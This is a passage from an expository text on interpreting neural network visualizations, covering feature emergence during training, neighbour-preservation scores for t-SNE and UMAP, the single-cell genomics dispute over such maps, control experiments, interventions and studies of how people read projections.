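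The directions of the features changed too. Around step 1,000, most of them turned so sharply that the directions before and after were almost at right angles. They kept rotating afterwards, but more slowly. A feature could therefore be invisible early on in a shared PCA view fitted to the end of training, because it pointed in a different direction then. But for features that barely existed before step 1,000, the early vectors are very short and may be mostly noise, so part of the sharp turn may just reflect these features first forming.

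Simpler features tended to appear first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features in the smaller model. The correlation between a feature's complexity and the time of its peak was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in timing.

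They also connected the curves to the model's behaviour. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, then features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features destroyed the model's performance on this task, and keeping only a few dozen largely preserved it. These tests are stronger evidence than the curves alone, although the task is simple and all the results come from one family of models.

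### Three checkpoints in a triangle

A feature can be present without affecting a given task, so Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (*Crosscoding Through Time*, 2025) plotted how much each feature matters for subject–verb agreement instead of the length of its direction. They trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each.

For every feature and checkpoint $c$, they estimated how much setting the feature to zero would shift the model from the right verb form towards the wrong one. They call this the *indirect effect*, $\text{IE}_c$, and convert it to a share:

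$$r_c=\frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{|\text{IE}_1|+|\text{IE}_2|+|\text{IE}_3|}.$$

The three shares add up to 1, so each feature has an exact position, without any projection, in a triangle with one corner per checkpoint. A feature that matters only at the first checkpoint is at the first checkpoint's corner, and one that matters equally at all three is in the centre. The triangle doesn't show the size of the effect, so Bayazit and colleagues plot only the features with the largest effects. It doesn't show the sign either, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and harms at another looks the same as one that helps at both.

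For Pythia-1B, they used checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Here are three of the features they labelled:

| The feature responds to | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word part "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

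Early features often detected particular words or word endings, while later ones covered whole grammatical classes. Accuracy had passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, so it did not show that many important features were specific to the last checkpoint.

The timing fits the curves by Ge and colleagues. Pythia models train on about 2 million tokens per step, so the turning point at step 1,000 comes at roughly 2 billion tokens, between the first two checkpoints here. But with only three checkpoints, a feature that appeared after 10 billion tokens and vanished before 286 billion would probably not show up. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints affects the conclusions. Their labels also involve some judgement, and they approximate the indirect effects using gradients.

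They used the same approach to follow several languages in BLOOM, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens, many features worked in only one language, such as a detector for the main verb in English. By 341 billion tokens, languages written in the Latin alphabet shared noticeably more of their ten most important features than at 55 billion, though accuracy had hardly changed. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages only detected punctuation or brackets.

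## Checking whether a picture reflects the network

A picture of a network can mislead in three ways: the projection may distort the activations, the activations may have had the same pattern before training, or the pattern may be real and learned but make no difference to the network's outputs. Each problem needs its own test, because a picture can pass one and fail the others.

### Counting the neighbours a map keeps

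The usual test of a projection counts how many of each point's nearest neighbours are still its nearest neighbours on the page. Let $N_k(i)$ be the $k$ points closest to point $i$ in the full space, and $M_k(i)$ the $k$ dots closest to it on the map. For $n$ points, the share of neighbours kept is

$$Q_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap M_k(i)|}{k}.$$

Random placement scores $k/(n-1)$ on average. Gigante and colleagues used scores of this kind, with $k=10$, to compare M-PHATE with t-SNE.

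Suppose a layer has two units, and six photographs produce the activations below. Two programs reduce each pair of activations to a position on a line. Map A uses unit 1's activation as the position, and map B uses the positions in the last column.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Position on map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cat 3 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Bus 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
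| Bus 2 | 4 | 10 | 23 |
| Bus 3 | 9 | 10 | 21 |

In the full space, cat 1's nearest neighbour is cat 2, at a distance of 3. On map A its nearest neighbour is bus 1, and on map B it is cat 3. Neither map keeps the nearest neighbour of any of the other five photographs, so both maps score 0 for $k=1$. For $k=2$, each cat's neighbours in the full space are the other two cats, and each bus's are the other two buses. Map B keeps all 12 of these neighbours and map A keeps 3.

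| Score | Map A | Map B | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours kept, $k=1$ | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Neighbours kept, $k=2$ | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| Nearest dot belongs to the same class | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The last row shows the neighbourhood hit from the section on hidden units, with one neighbour instead of six. Map B has the maximum score, although no point keeps its nearest neighbour. A claim that a map preserves neighbours is therefore hard to judge without knowing $k$ and whether the score counts only the same points or any points of the same class.

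The average can also hide individual dots that are badly placed. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a handwritten 8 with 15 neighbours in UMAP's graph. Twelve of them, nearly all 8s, belong to one group, and the other three are 1s in a different group. The dot can't be in both places, so an ordinary map hides one of the connections. An 8 doesn't look much like a 1, but UMAP measured distance by differences between pixels (after PCA), and by that measure they were close. A neighbour score can't detect this mismatch between distance and appearance, because it uses the same distance measure to define neighbours. For activations, the choice of measure includes whether to z-score the units first.

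*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites a theoretical result that any method that maps data to a small, fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all inputs. "Almost all" refers to all possible arrangements of points, and the activations of a trained network are not a typical arrangement, so how much a particular map loses still has to be measured.

### The case against two-dimensional maps

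The sharpest dispute over these maps is in biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells, treat each cell as a point with one axis per gene, and draw the cells with t-SNE or UMAP. Plotting activation vectors involves the same geometric problem.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that such maps do more harm than good, even for a first look at the data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full space and on the map, using the *Jaccard distance*

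$$J=1-\frac{|N\cap M|}{|N\cup M|}.$$

The Jaccard distance $J$ between the two lists of neighbours averaged above 0.7, which means that the maps lost at least 54% of the neighbours on average. If a share $r$ of the $k$ neighbours survives, the two lists together contain $(2-r)k$ different cells, so $J=1-r/(2-r)$, and a $J$ of 0.7 corresponds to a loss of 54%, not 70%. This is a heavy loss, although random placement would lose 99.7% in a data set of 10,000 cells.

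Distances were less reliable. Chari and Pachter picked out small groups of cells that were all equally close together, and others that were all equally far apart. The two kinds of group looked the same in the UMAP plot. They also calculated that preserving every distance among 10,000 cells to within 20% takes at least 1,842 dimensions. This is a worst-case figure, since points that already lie on a plane need only two.

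Two of their other tests are relevant to comparing networks. In one, two methods of merging data sets mixed the cells to a similar degree, but UMAP showed one result as well mixed and the other as separate. A reader could see the same kind of false difference between two networks. In the other, they fitted UMAP to real cells and then placed uniformly random points on the same map, where the points took on a structure like that of the cells. Someone who fits UMAP to activations from one checkpoint and uses it to place those from another could also see structure that isn't there.

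Chari and Pachter's best-known argument uses a map of cells shaped like an elephant. They made it with Picasso, a program they built to arrange cells in any chosen outline while trying to keep the distances between them. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP at preserving the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. They concluded that the shapes in ordinary maps are as arbitrary as the elephant.

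### The replies

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant scores and then objected to them. Both scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. When they counted each cell's ten nearest neighbours instead, the elephant did badly:

| Share of the ten nearest dots | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
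| Also among the ten nearest in the full space | 15% to 40% | Under 5% |
| Of the same cell type | Over 90% | Under 62% |

As in map B, the exact neighbours mostly change, but the new ones come from the same group. This is a good answer to the elephant argument. The cell types themselves came from clustering the data, which could favour maps that show clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

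Lause and colleagues also found that the cell types were much more clearly separated on the maps than in the full space. They take this as a sign that distances in the full space are a poor guide and may not be worth preserving. But a method that exaggerates clusters would produce the same result, and there is now a proof that t-SNE can exaggerate clusters in this way. Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours on the map predicted its type consistently worse than its neighbours in more dimensions, while Lause and colleagues found the map's predictions about as good or better. The two papers used different numbers of neighbours (50 and 10) and partly different data, so neither result refutes the other.

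Both sides accept that the maps distort distances, and both advise against calculating anything from the positions of the dots. They still disagree about using the maps for exploration. In the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) side with Lause and colleagues. The 21 reviewers are not neutral, since they include Kobak and Leland McInnes, one of UMAP's inventors. On four data sets, they found that t-SNE kept the most neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling kept distances best. They recommend using a map to suggest hypotheses, testing them by other means, and publishing a score with any map that plays a big part in an argument.

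The choice of scores can determine which method wins a comparison. Bae, Jeon and Seo (2025) warn that using several closely related scores favours methods that are good at whatever those scores measure. PCA won Chari and Pachter's elephant test, which relied on two distance scores, but t-SNE and UMAP won when Lause and colleagues added four scores for neighbours and groups.

The defenders seem right that maps are useful for exploring networks. The house-number maps showed dark and light versions of each digit, which nobody was looking for and a targeted analysis would probably have missed. Chari and Pachter's objections are strongest when the map is the only evidence for a claim.

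### Whether training produced the pattern

A map can accurately show structure in the activations that training did little to create. The basic control is to map the same network with its random starting weights, using the same inputs, projection and settings. Rauber and colleagues did this on MNIST and found that the digits already formed clear groups before training.

A map that uses only training images will make the network look better than it is. One convolutional network trained on SVHN had a neighbourhood hit of 93.8% on its training images and 85.0% on new ones, while a fully connected network scored 71.4% and 67.0%. Some of the separation on training images is therefore specific to those images.

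One way to use *shuffled labels* as a control is to train a second network on them. This network can still memorise the labels, but there is no real connection between images and labels for it to learn, so any pattern that both networks share can't depend on such a connection. Gigante and colleagues included a random-label network of this kind. Its units spread out far less on the map than those of the networks with dropout or weight penalties, though dropout and weight penalties may themselves explain part of the difference.

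The other way is to keep the network and the map, shuffle only the colours of the dots, and calculate the score again. This gives the score expected by chance, which depends on the sizes of the classes. If one class contains 90% of the dots and another 10%, the neighbourhood hit expected by chance is $0.9^2+0.1^2$, or 82%, so a high score may not show that the map separates the classes. The same control would work for Rauber and colleagues' unit maps, where each unit has the colour of the class it distinguishes best. Choosing the units' colours again with shuffled class labels would show how large the patches of colour get by chance.

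For a path through weight space, the corresponding control is the random walk described in the section on training paths.

### Other runs and other settings

A pattern may also be an accident of one run, either of the projection or of the training.

*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) gives an example of a projection splitting a class misleadingly. Two runs of UMAP used the same data and default settings. In the first map, one class appeared in two pieces with another class between them. In the second, nothing came between the pieces. A score calculated for each point showed that the whole class was connected in the full space, so the split was an artefact. A reader with only the first map could not have known this.

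A pattern that appears in every run may still not be real. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that projections of some data sets change from run to run, while others are extremely stable even though they are fitting noise. This is probably because every run uses the same data points, including the same chance clumps. The paper's remedy is to change the data slightly before each run, which should disturb chance clumps more than well-separated groups.

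Repeating the training is a different test, because it produces a different network. When Wang and colleagues did this for their susceptibility maps, the finished maps looked much alike. A pattern that appears in only one training run may still describe that network accurately, but it is a poor basis for claims about networks in general.

The settings need checking too. Chari and Pachter drew one collection of mouse embryo cells with 5 neighbours and again with 50. With one setting, some groups of cells seemed to exist only in embryos grown outside the womb, or only in those grown inside it, but with the other, these groups merged into regions that both kinds of embryo shared. The same happened with t-SNE when they changed the perplexity. In a picture comparing two checkpoints of a network, a change of setting could similarly make a group of activations seem to appear during training. Wang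 and colleagues tried a wide range of neighbour counts for this reason.

### Removing what the picture singles out

None of these controls shows whether the network uses the pattern. An *intervention* tests this by changing or removing the relevant units or directions and measuring what happens to the output.

The exclusive-or network from the first section, whose output depends only on the second of its two PCA directions, shows how far a picture and an intervention can disagree. To remove a direction, replace every activation vector's position along it with the average position:

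| Input | Output of the network | First direction removed | Second direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing the direction that dominates the PCA plot changes nothing. Removing the other one destroys the network's ability to do the task.

Interventions can also mislead. Removing the second direction changes the activation vector for input (1, 0) to (0.75, −0.25), which ReLU units cannot produce because their outputs are never negative. In a deep network, such a vector might disrupt later layers even if they never used the direction. Researchers therefore also remove random directions of the same size for comparison, as Gurnee and colleagues and Todd and colleagues did in their work on line breaks.

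The effect of removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its output. Suppose a unit outputs 5 for every input, and the output unit's bias subtracts that 5. Replacing the unit's output with its average changes nothing, but setting it to zero shifts every answer by 5, even though the unit carries no information about the input.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a unit is unused because removing it has no effect. If two hidden units both output 1 when a cat is present, and the output unit fires when their sum exceeds 0.5, then removing either one doesn't change whether the output unit fires, but removing both does.

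An intervention supported a visual reading of Rauber and colleagues' house-number maps. Retraining on edge images, which removed the difference between light and dark digits, improved accuracy as predicted. It also raised the neighbourhood hit by 9.06 percentage points for the fully connected network and 1.43 for the convolutional one. But the intervention changed the inputs rather than the hidden units, and it produced new networks, so it doesn't show what the original networks did with the light and dark groups. A more direct test would move an activation vector from a digit's light group to its dark group in the original network and check whether the predicted digit changes.

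In the work by Todd and colleagues, an intervention contradicted the visual reading that a neater character-count helix means better counting. Inserting a neater helix into the original model barely reduced its errors, although removing the helix had damaged the line breaks.

### How accurately people read these maps

A map can pass all these tests and still mislead the person looking at it. The most detailed experiment on this is in Xia and colleagues' *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021). They showed 60 people, mostly computer science graduate students, scatter plots of eight data sets drawn in grey dots with 12 projection methods. People answered by drawing a loop around a group of dots.

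*Precision* is the share of the circled dots that belonged to the correct group in the full data, and *recall* is the share of the correct group that people circled. The first two columns of numbers are averages over all 12 methods.

| Task | Precision | Recall | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the separate groups | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.89 (UMAP) |
| Find the group a marked dot belongs to | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.86 (UMAP) |
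| Find the group nearest to a marked one | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.44 (UMAP) |
| Find the densest group | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.41 (t-SNLE, a linear relative of t-SNE) |

People were fairly good at finding groups but poor at comparing their distances or densities. t-SNE came second to UMAP on both of the easier tasks, with a precision of 0.85 on each. Xia and colleagues expected PCA to do best on the third task because it preserves large distances much better than UMAP, but its precision was only 0.39. Its recall was 0.74, which suggests that groups overlapped on the PCA plots and people circled several of them at once.

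These errors combine the map's distortion with the reader's mistakes, and the experiment can't separate the two. The conditions were also favourable. Xia and colleagues chose data sets whose classes at least one method could separate visually, and 20 other students, who knew the number and size of the classes, had picked the best settings for each method. Someone exploring an unfamiliar layer has no such help. None of the data sets contained activations from a network, though one consisted of handwritten digits.

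In practice, people often use the maps for the tasks that went badly. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly read meaning into the distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve those distances. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and found that 44% gave no reason for their choice of projection. In interviews with 12 researchers who use projections, several regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism".

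Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging distances, densities or how well classes separate. This last limitation matters because people often draw pictures of networks to show how well a layer separates its classes. The work by Lause and colleagues partly supports this use, since neighbours on their maps mostly belonged to the right class. Even so, the gap between two classes on a t-SNE or UMAP map shouldn't count as evidence of how far apart they are in the layer.

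Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* that people tend to choose visually interesting projections over faithful ones. The bias was stronger when colours marked the classes, as they do in most maps of hidden layers, and when people had less time to look. Visual appeal isn't always a bad guide, though. In the experiment by Xia and colleagues, people liked UMAP and t-SNE best and also found groups most accurately with them.

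de Bodt and colleagues note that studies of how people use these maps are still rare, and some of the existing ones record only opinions. The 54 participants in *DumbleDR* (2021) chose the projections they preferred, and the students who tried NeuroViz rated the tool without having to answer questions about its diagrams.

The order in which people see pictures can also affect how they judge them. In five experiments, *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization* found that, under some conditions, people judged how separated the classes were in the same scatter plot differently depending on which plots they had seen before. An animation of training normally starts with mixed classes and ends with separated ones, so viewers may judge the final map differently from people who see only that map. One could check for this by showing the checkpoints in random order and asking viewers to judge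 each one.
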